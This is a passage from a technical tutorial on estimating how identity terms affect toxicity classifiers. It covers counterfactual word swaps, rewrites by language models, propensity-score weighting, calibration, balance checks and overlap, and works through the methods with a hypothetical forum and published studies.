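where an error counts as 1 and a correct verdict as 0. This is the source of the figures of 8.3 points for Hy4 and 4.4 for DeepSeek by which the models missed hateful statements about women more often. Hy4 also missed statements about immigrants 2.9 points more often. The signed measure shows that Hy4's reversals are far from random. They affected about 34 templates, and in 30 of these the model missed the version about women while catching the same statement about other groups.

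The models' explanations fit this pattern. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. A similar contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates. A language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict, so the explanations are weaker evidence than the verdicts.

Wang and Song then added a definition of hate speech to the prompt that listed sex among the protected characteristics. The excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was large enough to rule out chance. The definition did not mention immigration status, and Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. An identity term's effect depends on the prompt as well as the model, so an auditor should test the prompt that the operator uses. All four models come from Chinese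 developers and the test sentences are in English, so the effects may differ in size for other models.

### Swaps that break the text

Swapping terms is harder in real comments than in templates. Bauer and colleagues swapped terms in Dutch social media posts. Dutch adjectives change their endings to match the noun, and some words, such as the one for "Chinese", are both nouns and adjectives, so many swaps produced ungrammatical sentences. A classifier may react to the bad grammar, and the analyst will mistake that reaction for an effect of the group mentioned.

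Other swaps are grammatical but make no sense. "Coming out as female" became "coming out as young", and a post about speaking Dutch became one about speaking "Latina". Word lists also match terms that don't refer to a group in context. The Dutch idiom "iemand zwart maken", literally "to make someone black", means to discredit someone, and replacing "black" with "white" leaves nonsense. Several words may also need to change together, as in Garg and colleagues' example of "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple".

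One remedy is to discard improbable sentences. Bauer and colleagues used the language model GPT-2 to estimate how probable each sentence was, and kept a swap only if the new sentence was at least as probable as the original. This filter still let through errors like "coming out as young". A better filter would also reject some useful swaps. In a sentence telling Moroccans to go back to their country, Bauer and colleagues expect the filter to accept "Turks" but not "Germans", because people in the Netherlands direct such remarks at minorities. The remaining swaps would then mostly compare one minority with another, and the audit could miss a difference between minorities and the majority.

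Swapping can also leave an indirect reference to the original group. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, point out that people write "transgender athletes" but usually "athletes" for everyone else. Replacing "transgender" with "cisgender", the word for people who are not transgender, gives "cisgender athletes", which still brings transgender people to mind, so both texts in the comparison refer to transgender people, directly or indirectly.

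### What model-generated rewrites repair

A language model can rewrite the whole sentence instead of replacing one word. Fryer and colleagues instructed Google's LaMDA to rewrite comments so that they were "not about Muslims". In a comment on whether Islam requires headscarves, it changed the headscarves to yarmulkes and the Muslim woman to a Jewish man, which kept the argument coherent. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) describes a smaller model, trained on rewrites by people, that also finds other words for the same person, such as "she" and "her". Its output matched human rewrites more closely than the output of word-list systems did.

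Fryer and colleagues compared editing methods on 200 harmless comments about Islam from CivilComments. Three of the researchers judged the edits without knowing which method had produced them. They counted an edit as good if it was fluent, no longer referred to Islam, deserved the same toxicity label as the original and stayed reasonably close to it in meaning. They then ran the good edits through Perspective API.

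| Method | Fluent | Good | Average change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the terms | 46.6% | 33.0% | −0.17 |
| Swapping in Christian terms | 96.5% | 84.5% | −0.08 |
| Rewriting with LaMDA | 95.7% | 62.3% | −0.15 |

The swaps did better than LaMDA's rewrites, helped by a hand-made list that matched each Islamic term with a Christian one. In smaller tests on comments about Judaism, transgender people and sexual orientation, the two methods did about equally well. The rewrites' main weakness was that many still referred to the original group. LaMDA had produced up to 16 versions of each comment, and about half of the failures had a usable version lower in the ranking, so better selection would have helped.

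The last column shows how much the choice of edit affects the estimate. Mentioning Islam raised the toxicity score by 0.08 compared with mentioning Christianity, and by 0.17 compared with mentioning no religion. Fryer and colleagues suggest that Perspective API may treat every religion as a sign of toxicity, in which case a swap between religions would miss part of the effect. But the three averages also cover different comments, because each includes only the comments that the method could edit well. Deletion works best where the term is an adjective that can be removed, as in "the Muslim woman", so its average is weak evidence about comments whose whole argument concerns Islam.

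Rewriting also introduces changes that nobody asked for. Sometimes they are obvious: LaMDA turned a remark about people being born transgender into one about people being born left-handed, and a model in the Dutch study replaced a football club's colours with words about education. Smaller changes are harder to spot, and they can bias the estimate if they tend to go in one direction. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o's habit of correcting typos did just that, and they propose rewriting each text twice. Write R₀(x) for a rewrite that removes the feature and R₁(x) for one that adds it. For a text that has the feature, the simple estimate and the corrected one are

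simple: f(x) − f(R₀(x))

corrected: f(R₁(R₀(x))) − f(R₀(x))

The corrected version compares two texts that have both been through the language model, so both have lost their typos.

To test the method, the researchers chose a feature that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6 on their reward model. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. The simple estimate compares these two scores, which would mean that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. A second rewrite restored the vowel but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6. The corrected estimate compares the two rewrites and gives the correct answer of zero. As the researchers added more typos, the simple estimate moved further from zero while the corrected one stayed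 close to it.

The correction relies on two assumptions, and both could fail for identity terms. First, the unintended changes must follow the same pattern whether the model adds the feature or removes it. A language model that softens its tone when adding a reference to Muslims, but not when removing one, would violate this assumption, and the softer tone would hide part of any penalty. Second, the unintended changes must add the same amount to the score with or without the feature. Toxicity scores cannot exceed 1, so a change that greatly raises the score of a mild comment may barely affect one that already scores 0.95.

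## Weighting naturally occurring texts by the propensity score

Inverse propensity weighting (IPW) needs no edited texts. It compares comments that people wrote with the identity term and comments that people wrote without it, and it weights them so that both groups contain the same mix of contexts. The procedure has five steps:

1. Mark each text as containing the term (T = 1) or not (T = 0), and record its outcome Y, which may be a classifier score or a human label.
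2. Delete the term wherever it occurs, which leaves the context X.
3. Train a model to predict from X whether the term was there. Its output is the estimated propensity score, ê(X).
4. Give each text with the term the weight 1/ê(X), and each text without it the weight 1/(1 − ê(X)).
5. Calculate the weighted mean outcome in each group and subtract.

Step 2 is essential. A model that could see the term would predict it perfectly, with a score of 1 for every text that contains it and 0 for every other text. All the weights would then equal 1, and the result would be the raw gap. Replacing the term with a placeholder causes the same problem, since only texts with the term would have the placeholder. (Some contexts reveal the term even after deletion.)

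In the example forum, the propensity score is 0.5 in heated threads and 0.05 in ordinary ones.

| Comments | Number | Weight | Weighted number | Flagged | Weighted flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the term, heated | 1,000 | 1/0.5 = 2 | 2,000 | 700 | 1,400 |
| With the term, ordinary | 400 | 1/0.05 = 20 | 8,000 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Without the term, heated | 1,000 | 1/0.5 = 2 | 2,000 | 600 | 1,200 |
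| Without the term, ordinary | 7,600 | 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05 | 8,000 | 380 | 400 |

After weighting, each group represents the whole forum, with 2,000 heated comments and 8,000 ordinary ones. The weighted flag rate is 34% (3,400 of 10,000) with the term and 16% (1,600 of 10,000) without it. The difference is 18 percentage points, the same ATE as before. Each comment in an ordinary thread that contains the term counts 20 times because only one in 20 comments there contains it.

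### Why weighting removes the confounding

The general formula is

ATE = E[ TY / e(X) − (1 − T)Y / (1 − e(X)) ]

Consider the first half, for texts with a particular context x. Texts without the term contribute zero, because T = 0. Texts with the term make up a share e(x) of the total, and the formula divides their outcomes by e(x), so the two cancel:

E[ TY / e(X) | X = x ] = e(x) × E[ Y(1) | T = 1, X = x ] / e(x) = E[ Y(1) | X = x ]

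The last step uses unconfoundedness, under which texts with the term have the same average Y(1) as all texts in the same context. Averaging over contexts then gives E[Y(1)], and the second half of the formula gives E[Y(0)] in the same way. The division is possible only if e(x) is never 0 or 1, which is the overlap condition.

With two types of thread, propensity weighting gives the same result as averaging the two effects, weighted by the size of each type. Unlike that average, propensity weighting also works when almost every context is unique.

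*ATE I*, a tutorial chapter on binary treatments, tests the method on a change of wording whose effect is known. In a survey experiment, about half of the respondents were asked whether the government spends too much on "welfare", and the rest whether it spends too much on "assistance to the poor". The wording changed the share of "yes" answers by 34.7 percentage points. The chapter then discards respondents selectively, so that those left in the "welfare" group are younger and more liberal than those in the other group. This reduces the raw gap to 28.9 points. Weighting by age, political views and four other characteristics brings the estimate back to 33.9, with a standard error of 1.4. The test is easy, though, because the imbalance comes entirely from two characteristics that the survey recorded, and nobody can be sure that the same is true of recorded characteristics in forum comments.

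### Normalised weights

In the table, the weights in each group add up to 10,000, the number of comments in the forum, but weights based on estimated scores usually don't. If a model estimates the propensity in ordinary threads at 0.04 instead of 0.05, the 400 comments with the term there each get a weight of 25, and the weights in the group with the term add up to 12,000. Dividing the weighted flags by 10,000 then gives a flag rate of 39% with the term and 16% without it, an effect of 23 points. If the classifier had flagged every comment, the same calculation would give rates of 120% and 99%, an apparent effect of about 21 points even though the term made no difference.

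The remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights in each group instead:

ATE estimate = Σ(TY/ê) / Σ(T/ê) − Σ((1 − T)Y/(1 − ê)) / Σ((1 − T)/(1 − ê))

where each sum runs over all texts. Statisticians call this the Hájek estimator. With the mistaken score of 0.04 it gives 32.5% − 16.1% = 16.4 points, much closer to 18, and it gives zero if the classifier flags everything. In one example in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, the unnormalised estimate is −1.516 and the normalised one −0.156, which is far closer to the results of other methods. There is little reason to use the unnormalised version on real data.

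### Weights for the ATT

The choice of weights determines which population the groups represent. For the ATT, each text with the term gets a weight of 1, and the analyst weights the other texts so that, as a group, they resemble the texts with the term.

| Estimand | Weight with the term | Weight without the term |
|---|---|---|
| ATE | 1/e | 1/(1 − e) |
| ATT | 1 | e/(1 − e) |
| ATU | (1 − e)/e | 1 |

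In heated threads, the weight e/(1 − e) is 0.5/0.5 = 1, so the 1,000 comments without the term still count as 1,000. In ordinary threads it is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, so the 7,600 comments without the term count as 400. The weighted group now has 1,000 heated and 400 ordinary comments, the same numbers as the group with the term. It contains 600 + 380/19 = 620 flags, a rate of 44.3%. The flag rate with the term is 57.1%, so the ATT is 12.9 points.

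### Matching

Matching is an alternative to weighting. The analyst pairs each text that has the term with a text that lacks it but has nearly the same propensity score, and then compares the two groups. This normally estimates the ATT. In the forum, the analyst would match the 1,000 heated comments with the term to all 1,000 heated comments without it, and the 400 ordinary comments with the term to 400 of the 7,600 ordinary comments without it. On average, 20 of the 400 matched ordinary comments without the term would be flagged, so the estimate would again be about 12.9 points.

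Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Implicit Gender Bias*, used matching to study whether people write differently to women and to men. They had 24.6 million replies to Facebook posts by 412 members of the US Congress and 105 other public figures. The treatment was the gender of the post's writer, and the post itself was a confounder. Words such as "sexual" and "assault" were more typical of posts by congresswomen, so replies to women might contain more sexual language because of what the posts were about.

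Field and Tsvetkov trained a neural network to estimate from a post's text the probability that a woman had written it, which is the post's propensity score. They paired each woman's post with the man's post that had the closest score, discarded any post without a close enough match, and kept equal numbers of replies to the two posts in each pair. Matched posts can be about quite different subjects if a woman was equally likely to have written either. Such a difference isn't evidence of a mistake, because matching on the propensity score makes the two groups similar as a whole.

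Instead of calculating an ATT, Field and Tsvetkov trained one classifier on replies to public figures and another on replies to politicians. Each predicted the gender of the person addressed, and they treated replies confidently assigned to women as likely to be biased. The most influential words for public figures concerned appearance and sex, while those for politicians were more mixed. They then tested whether the classifiers could identify the gender-related cases among 1,604 reports of microaggressions, small slights that express prejudice. With all of their controls for confounding, accuracy was 57.0% for the classifier trained on public figures and 49.9% for the one trained on politicians, against 49.8% for random guessing. These results offer little support for the method, although Field and Tsvetkov point out that removing confounders makes the prediction task harder by design.

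The study also shows where matching fails. Replies to a politician may reflect their office or home state as well as their gender, but there is only one senior senator from Massachusetts, so no man could be matched to her. For such traits, Field and Tsvetkov instead trained the classifier to ignore features that identify individuals. Discarding posts without a match also means that the result describes only the remaining posts, which may not be the population the analyst wanted to study.

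### FACE and FACT

Khademi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, turned the ATE and the ATT into fairness criteria. Let A be a protected attribute such as gender, with values a and a′. A decision rule is *fair on average causal effect* (FACE) if

E[ Y(a) − Y(a′) ] = 0

over the whole population, and *fair on average causal effect on the treated* (FACT) if

E[ Y(a) − Y(a′) | A = a ] = 0

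over the members of one group. The forum's classifier fails both, with effects of 18 and 12.9 points.

To estimate FACE, Khademi and colleagues used *stabilised weights*, which replace the 1 in the usual weight with the overall share of the group:

P(A = a) / P(A = a | X)

In the forum, 14% of comments contain the term, so those comments would get weights of 0.14/0.5 = 0.28 in heated threads and 0.14/0.05 = 2.8 in ordinary ones. These are the earlier weights, 2 and 20, multiplied by 0.14. This scaling cancels out of a normalised mean, but it keeps each group at its actual size in a weighted regression like the one Khademi and colleagues used. They estimated FACT by matching and then running another regression.

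They tested the criteria on three datasets. In 1,000 artificial records with no discrimination, both estimates were practically zero. The second dataset contained 46,033 people from Adult, a standard collection of income records. Women's odds of earning more than $50,000 a year were 0.34 times men's by the FACE estimate and 0.56 times by a FACT estimate. Both estimates point to discrimination against women, provided the other recorded attributes capture all the confounding.

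The third dataset covered 7,593 police stops in New York in 2014. The FACE estimate was that the odds of a stop ending in arrest were 1.31 times as high for Black-Hispanic men as for white men (p = 0.03). None of the four FACT estimates was statistically significant. On the log-odds scale, the FACE estimate was 0.273, and the FACT estimates ranged from 0.049 to 0.324, with standard errors between 0.16 and 0.19. These results are consistent with a true FACT value equal to the FACE estimate, so they don't establish a disagreement between the two criteria, although Khademi and colleagues treat them as one.

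The criteria refer to a difference in average outcomes, but for yes-or-no outcomes the regressions give odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1.31 could mean a rise from 50% to 57% or from 2% to 2.6%. An auditor who wants to know how many extra comments a classifier flags should report the difference in weighted flag rates.

### What changes with text

Khademi and colleagues designed their methods for tables in which each row is a person and the protected attribute has its own column. An analyst can remove that column without affecting the others, but an identity term is part of the sentence around it. The Adult data also has only 45 columns besides gender, whereas a collection of comments may contain tens of thousands of different words. Even in their tables, Khademi and colleagues found no pairs of people who matched exactly on every attribute.

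Most words in a comment don't matter for confounding. *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference* (2019) points out that adjustment requires only the parts of a text that predict the treatment and the outcome. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) therefore defines the propensity score using only the confounding part of the text. But nobody labels those parts in advance, so the model has to find them. For this, analysts often use neural language models instead of the simple regressions used for tabular data. These models pick up subtler patterns but tend to be overconfident.

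### Why calibration matters more than accuracy

A propensity model should be judged by its probabilities, because IPW uses those rather than the model's guesses about whether the term is present. In the forum, suppose one model puts the propensity in ordinary threads at 0.05 and another puts it at 0.01. Both guess "absent" for every comment in those threads, so their guesses are equally accurate. But the second model gives comments there that contain the term a weight of 100 instead of 20, which lowers the normalised estimate from 18 points to 10.8.

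The probabilities need to be *calibrated*. *Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (2024) explains that if a calibrated model gives a group of cases a score of 0.8, about 80% of them should have received the treatment. Deshpande and Kuleshov (2023), in *Calibrated and Conformal Propensity Scores for Causal Effect Estimation*, proved that for any uncalibrated model, unnormalised IPW gives the wrong answer for some pattern of outcomes. They also proved that a calibrated model never gives scores more extreme than the true ones. If the term has at least a 5% chance of appearing in every context, no calibrated score can be below 0.05, so no text with the term can have a weight above 20.

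Propensity scores must be calibrated, but they must also distinguish between contexts that differ in ways that affect the outcome. A model that gave every comment in the forum a score of 0.14 would be perfectly calibrated, since 14% of comments contain the term. But it would give every comment with the term the same weight, so the estimate would be the raw gap of 45.7 points.

Small errors in the estimated propensity matter most when the term is rare. Estimating a propensity of 0.50 as 0.49 barely changes the weight, but estimating 0.02 as 0.01 doubles it from 50 to 100. Ordinary calibration measures count these errors equally. *Stabilized Inverse Probability Weighting via Isotonic Calibration* (2024) warns that a model can therefore score well on such a measure and still produce poor weights, and proposes measuring the error in the weights themselves. The warning is especially relevant to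 identity terms, which are rare in most collections of text.

Analysts can recalibrate a model after training. They set aside some texts, compare the model's scores on them with how often the term actually appears, and learn a correction. *Temperature scaling* is a simple version. If z is the logarithm of the odds that the model assigns to the term, the corrected score is

ê = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/M))

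where M is the single number that best fits the texts set aside. A value above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5. With M = 1.5, for example, a score of 0.01 becomes about 0.045, and the weight for a text with the term falls from 100 to about 22. The order of the scores stays the same, and so do the model's guesses.

Li, Culotta and Mattei (2026), in *Using Text-Based Causal Inference to Disentangle Factors Influencing Online Review Ratings*, tested temperature scaling on estimates from text. They used 677,210 reviews of American schools to estimate, among other effects, how mentions of bullying affect a school's average rating. They removed every review that contained a bullying keyword, so that the model had to predict the treatment from the school's other reviews. The model was a version of CausalBERT, a neural network that learns to predict the treatment and the outcome together.

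Keith and colleagues note that such methods are hard to evaluate because the true effects in real text are unknown. Li and colleagues therefore built test data with a known effect. They inserted sentences about academic difficulties into the reviews of half the schools and sampled schools so that these sentences were linked both to mentions of bullying and to ratings. Temperature scaling reduced the error of the IPW estimates at every strength of confounding. It helped most at the highest strength, where 10% of schools with the inserted sentences had reviews that mentioned bullying, compared with 90% of the others. The text predicts the treatment well in such data, so an overconfident model is likely to give scores very close to 0 or 1.

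When there was no confounding, however, the adjusted estimates were often worse than the raw comparison. In the original data, schools whose reviews mentioned bullying had ratings 0.26 standard deviations lower than other schools. Adjustment, which here also used an outcome model, reduced the difference to 0.16, but the results depended on how the model was tuned. Putting more emphasis on predicting the treatment moved the estimate back towards 0.26.

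The test data contained equal numbers of schools with and without mentions of bullying, which is an easier case than a rare identity term. If a term appears in 2% of comments, pulling every score towards 0.5 can make the average score too high. Platt scaling avoids this by adding a second number that can shift all the scores up or down, and isotonic regression avoids it by fitting any correction that keeps the scores in order. Klaassen, Rabenseifner and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration Strategies for Robust Causal Estimation*, found in simulations that calibration made estimates more stable and, if the analyst divided the data suitably between training and calibration, did not harm methods that already worked well. They also report that earlier researchers who reserved separate data for each step got unstable results in small samples, which is a concern when only a few hundred texts contain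 the term.

### Checking balance

Correct weights make the two groups alike in every feature of the context, so an analyst can test the weights by treating a feature as if it were the outcome. The term cannot have changed the type of thread, for instance, so its estimated "effect" on the type of thread should be zero. In general, for any feature h(X),

E[ T h(X) / e(X) ] = E[ (1 − T) h(X) / (1 − e(X)) ]

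The next table applies this check to the four propensity models for the forum.

| Propensity scores (heated, ordinary) | Heated share with the term | Heated share without the term | Estimated ATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.05 (correct) | 20.0% | 20.0% | 18.0 |
| 0.50, 0.04 | 16.7% | 20.2% | 16.4 |
| 0.50, 0.01 | 4.8% | 20.7% | 10.8 |
| 0.14, 0.14 | 71.4% | 11.6% | 45.7 |

The check detects all three faulty models, including the one that is perfectly calibrated. It also doesn't use the outcome, so analysts can revise the propensity model until the groups balance without knowing how each revision changes the estimated effect.

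With text, the analyst has to choose which features to compare. Field and Tsvetkov compared words, using a score that is positive for words more typical of one gender's posts and negative for words more typical of the other's. For the politicians, the most extreme scores went from −34.0 and 17.9 before matching to −7.7 and 8.5 afterwards, so matching removed much but not all of the difference in vocabulary. Comparing words can miss differences in meaning, since a sarcastic comment may use the same words as a sincere one. Topic, length and tone are also worth checking.

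Sources disagree on how to judge the differences that remain. *A First Course in Causal Inference* recommends checking that they are not statistically significant. Khademi and colleagues instead compare the size of each difference with the feature's normal variation, because significance tests can mislead. Their approach is safer because discarding texts at random would make any difference less significant without making the groups more alike, and in a very large collection even a trivial difference is significant.

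The balance check should compare features of the texts as well as their propensity scores. Li and colleagues measured balance by how much the estimated scores of the two groups overlapped, and found that temperature scaling improved it. But pulling all the scores towards 0.5 increases this overlap even if the weighted texts have not become more similar.

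## Overlap between groups and the variance of the estimate

Correct weights remove confounding, but the estimate can still be very imprecise. In the forum's ordinary threads, 400 comments contain the term, and each gets a weight of 20 so that together they represent all 8,000 comments there. If the classifier had flagged one more of them, the estimated ATE would have risen by 0.2 percentage points.

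A hypothetical *sparse forum* is identical except that people use the term in only 0.5% of ordinary comments instead of 5%. Only 40 comments now represent the same 8,000, each with a weight of 200, so one extra flag among them moves the estimate by 2 points. The classifier is the same and the true ATE is still 18 points, but chance affects the estimate far more.

### The efficiency bound

There is a limit to how precise any estimate of the ATE can be. The *efficiency bound* is the smallest variance that a well-behaved estimator can have in large samples if the analyst assumes nothing about how the outcome depends on the context. For n texts it is

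variance ≥ (1/n) × { E[σ₁²(X)/e(X)] + E[σ₀²(X)/(1 − e(X))] + E[(τ(X) − ATE)²] }

Here σ₁²(X) is the variance of the outcome with the term among texts in the same context, σ₀²(X) is the same variance without the term, and τ(X) is the average effect in that context. This is the version given by Karim (2026), in *Three Routes to One Answer*, a tutorial on estimating the ATE. (D'Amour and colleagues print n to the power −1/2 in place of 1/n, which must be a misprint, since a direct calculation for the forum agrees with 1/n.)

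The first part is the outcome variance of texts with the term, divided by the propensity score, so a context where one comment in 20 contains the term contributes 20 times its outcome variance. The second part is the outcome variance of texts without the term, divided by the probability that the term is absent, so it becomes large where almost every text contains the term. The last part doesn't depend on the propensity score. It arises because effects differ between contexts and a sample may, by chance, contain a larger share of one context than the population does.

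For a yes-or-no outcome with rate p, the variance is p(1 − p). In heated threads, the flag rate for comments with the term is 70%, so the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The table multiplies each contribution by the share of comments in that type of thread.

| Part of the bound | Heated threads | Ordinary threads |
|---|---|---|
| With the term | 0.2 × 0.21/0.5 = 0.084 | 0.8 × 0.1875/0.05 = 3.000 |
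| Without the term | 0.2 × 0.24/0.5 = 0.096 | 0.8 × 0.0475/0.95 = 0.040 |
| Differences in effect | 0.2 × (0.10 − 0.18)² = 0.001 | 0.8 × (0.20 − 0.18)² = 0.000 |

The total is 3.22. Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.8 points, so a 95% confidence interval would run from about 14.5 to 21.5. The 400 ordinary comments with the term make up 4% of the data but account for 93% of the variance.

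In the sparse forum, the entry of 3.000 rises to 30.000 and the others barely change. The standard error becomes 5.5 points, and the interval runs from about 7 to 29. The analyst would need about 94,000 comments instead of 10,000 to bring the standard error back to 1.8 points.

A more sophisticated estimator would not reduce the variance much. *Estimating the average treatment effect under limited overlap* (Orihara, Komukai and Li, 2026) gives the variance of normalised IPW when the analyst knows the true propensity scores. By that formula, the standard error would be 1.9 points in the original forum and 5.6 in the sparse one, so IPW is already close to the limit.

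A very low propensity score adds little to the variance if few texts have it. In Karim's example, the score e equals √x/2, where x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The score can be arbitrarily close to zero, yet the average of 1/e is only 4. Likewise, if the sparse forum's ordinary threads held 1% of all comments instead of 80%, their comments with the term would contribute 0.375 to the bound instead of 30. An analyst should therefore check what share of the population has low scores, as well as how low the scores go.

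### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* expresses the same problem as a number of texts. For a group with weights w it is

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size is roughly how many equally weighted texts would give the same precision. In the original forum, 1,000 of the 1,400 comments with the term have a weight of 2 and the other 400 have a weight of 20. The weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to 164,000, so the effective sample size is 10,000²/164,000, or about 610. The sparse forum has 1,040 comments with the term, about a quarter fewer, but its effective sample size is about 62, which is 90% smaller.

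The group without the term loses little, since its 8,600 comments in the original forum count as about 8,050. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a real dataset with the same pattern. It estimates the effect of smoking on lead in the blood from a survey of 3,340 Americans, 679 of whom smoked. Some smokers had propensity scores close to zero. With weights for the ATE, the 679 smokers counted as 198, while the 2,661 non-smokers still counted as 2,481.

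An analyst can calculate the effective sample size before seeing any results, because it needs no outcome data. But it is informative only alongside checks of calibration and balance. The value can be high even when the weights are wrong. The faulty propensity model that scored every comment 0.14 would give an effective sample size of 1,400, the maximum, although it removes none of the confounding. The value can also be misleadingly low, because an overfitted propensity model may give extreme scores even when the true ones are moderate.

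### Strict overlap when texts have many features

Ordinary overlap only requires propensity scores strictly between 0 and 1. *Strict overlap* requires them to stay a fixed distance away from both ends:

η ≤ e(X) ≤ 1 − η

for some η above zero. No weight can then exceed 1/η. In the original forum η is 0.05 and the largest weight is 20. Many modern estimators depend on this condition for their guarantees of precision.

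Analysts usually want to adjust for as much of the text as possible, since a longer list of features is more likely to include the confounders. D'Amour and colleagues showed that a longer list also makes strict overlap harder to satisfy. They also showed that, under strict overlap, no classifier can predict the treatment from the features with accuracy above 1 − η. Even the best possible guess is wrong with probability equal to the smaller of e(X) and 1 − e(X), and both are at least η.

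An analyst can use this result to test for poor overlap. If a language model reads new comments with the term deleted and guesses correctly 99% of the time whether it was there, then η is at most 0.01, and some contexts need weights of 100 or more. For a term that occurs in 1% of comments, always guessing "absent" already achieves this accuracy. The warning still holds in that case because the average propensity score is 0.01, so some scores must be at least that low, and no choice of features can avoid weights of 100 or more if the target is the ATE.

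Another of their results limits how much the two groups of texts can differ. In the simplest case, half the texts contain the term, and the p features are uncorrelated with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Strict overlap then implies

average difference in means ≤ √( (1/(η(1 − η)) − 4) / p )

With η = 0.05, the limit is 0.41 standard deviations for 100 features and 0.04 for 10,000. A few features can still differ greatly, because the squared differences can add up to about 17 regardless of the number of features. For example, 17 features could each differ by a full standard deviation if all the others were perfectly balanced. But texts that mention Muslims differ from other texts in many small ways, and together these differences can make the term easy to guess.

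The limit does not shrink if the features are strongly correlated. In the extreme case where all 10,000 rise and fall together, they carry no more information than one. Text is partly like this, because words about the same topic tend to appear together, and a modest number of topics may account for much of the variation in vocabulary. But text also contains many separate clues, such as place names or turns of phrase, that each make the term slightly easier to guess. The theory doesn't determine which effect is stronger in a given collection, so the analyst has to measure how well the context predicts the term.

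Adjusting for less of the text can help. Clivio, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Deconfounding Scores and Representation Learning for Causal Effect Estimation with Weak Overlap*, proved that replacing the full set of features with a summary of them never makes overlap worse, by a measure closely tied to the efficiency bound. The estimand also stays the same if the summary keeps all the information needed to remove confounding. In their experiments on partly simulated data, summaries that predicted the outcome gave the most improvements over using all the features. The risk is that a summary leaves out a confounder. (Some texts fail the overlap condition only because their wording gives the term away, which is a separate problem.)

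### Why the ATT is easier for rare terms

The ATT has its own efficiency bound. Rearranged from the form that Clivio and colleagues give, it is

variance ≥ (1/(nπ²)) × E[ e(X)σ₁²(X) + e(X)²σ₀²(X)/(1 − e(X)) + e(X)(τ(X) − ATT)² ]

where π is the share of texts with the term. The formula never divides by e(X), only by 1 − e(X). A context where the term hardly ever appears contains few of the texts that the ATT describes, so a poor estimate of the effect there does little harm. This is why the ATT needs overlap on one side only, and why it suits rare terms.

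For the ATT, the contexts that can inflate the variance are those where the term almost always appears. If 98% of comments in a support group for gay parents contained "gay", each comment without it would get a weight of 0.98/0.02 = 49. Such contexts are uncommon for most identity terms, and the analyst can often identify them in advance.

The smallest possible standard error of the ATT rises by about a quarter, from 1.6 points in the original forum to 2.1 in the sparse forum, while the ATE's standard error triples. The ATT falls from 12.9 points to 10.4 because ordinary threads, where the effect is 20 points, contain 4% of the comments with the term in the sparse forum, compared with 29% in the original.

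The ATU averages over the texts that lack the term, so it requires comparable texts that contain it. In the sparse forum, its standard error would be at least 6.1 points, about three times that of the ATT.

### Clipping, trimming and overlap weights

Analysts often reduce extreme weights or remove the texts that have them. The table shows what three such methods would give in the two forums, with the smallest possible standard errors in brackets.

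| Method | Original forum | Sparse forum | Comments it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATE, no adjustment | 18.0 (1.8) | 18.0 (5.5) | All comments |
| Clipping at 0.1 | 24.5 | 47.4 | No definite group |
| Trimming at 0.1 | 10.0 (2.1) | 10.0 (2.1) | Heated threads only |
| Overlap weights | 14.3 (1.5) | 10.7 (2.0) | Mostly contexts where both kinds of comment are common |

*Clipping*, also called truncation, moves extreme propensity scores to a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, scores below 0.1 become 0.1 and scores above 0.9 become 0.9. An ordinary comment with the term then gets a weight of 10 in both forums, instead of 20 or 200. Liu and colleagues point out that the target is still the ATE after clipping, but the estimate may be biased.

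The bias can be large. In the original forum, heated threads make up 33% of the clipped group with the term and 19% of the group without it, so some of the confounding returns. The estimate of 24.5 points is larger than the effect in either type of thread and therefore isn't an average effect for any set of comments. In the sparse forum, the estimate of 47.4 is closer to the raw gap of 57.1 than to the ATE. Its standard error would be only about 2 points, so the analyst would report a narrow interval far from the true value. A lower threshold of 0.025, which Karim uses, would still give an estimate of 34.2 points.

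*Trimming* discards every text whose score falls outside a chosen range. A threshold of 0.1 removes all 8,000 ordinary comments from either forum. The remaining texts give a sound estimate of the effect in heated threads, 10 points, but no information about the threads where the classifier penalises the term most. D'Amour and colleagues proved that the share of texts kept cannot exceed the error rate of the best classifier for predicting the term, divided by the threshold. If a model can predict correctly 99% of the time whether a text contains the term, trimming at 0.1 keeps at most 10% of the texts.

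The choice of trimming threshold can also change the size and sign of the estimate. Karim tried trimming on a well-known dataset of 2,675 people, which compares participants in a job-training programme with a sample of the general population. The two groups hardly overlap. Without trimming, an estimator that combined weights with an outcome model gave an effect on yearly earnings of −$1,284. Trimming at 0.05 kept 16% of the people and gave +$484, and trimming at 0.1 kept 11% and gave −$27. The intervals for both trimmed estimates included zero, so the data are consistent with no effect among the people who remained, but they don't show which of the three estimates is closest to the ATE.

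*Overlap weights* reduce the influence of extreme texts gradually. Each text gets the probability of the treatment it did not receive, so the weight is 1 − e(X) with the term and e(X) without it. No weight can exceed 1. In the original forum's heated threads, every comment gets 0.5, and the 1,000 comments in each group count as 500. In ordinary threads, the 400 comments with the term get 0.95 each and the 7,600 without it get 0.05 each, so both sets count as 380. The estimate is

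(500 × 10 + 380 × 20) / 880 = 14.3 points.

In the sparse forum, the ordinary comments count as only about 40 in each group, and the estimate falls to 10.7. The classifier treats the term the same way in both forums. Overlap weights, like the ATT, can therefore produce a difference between two identity terms that comes only from where people use each one.

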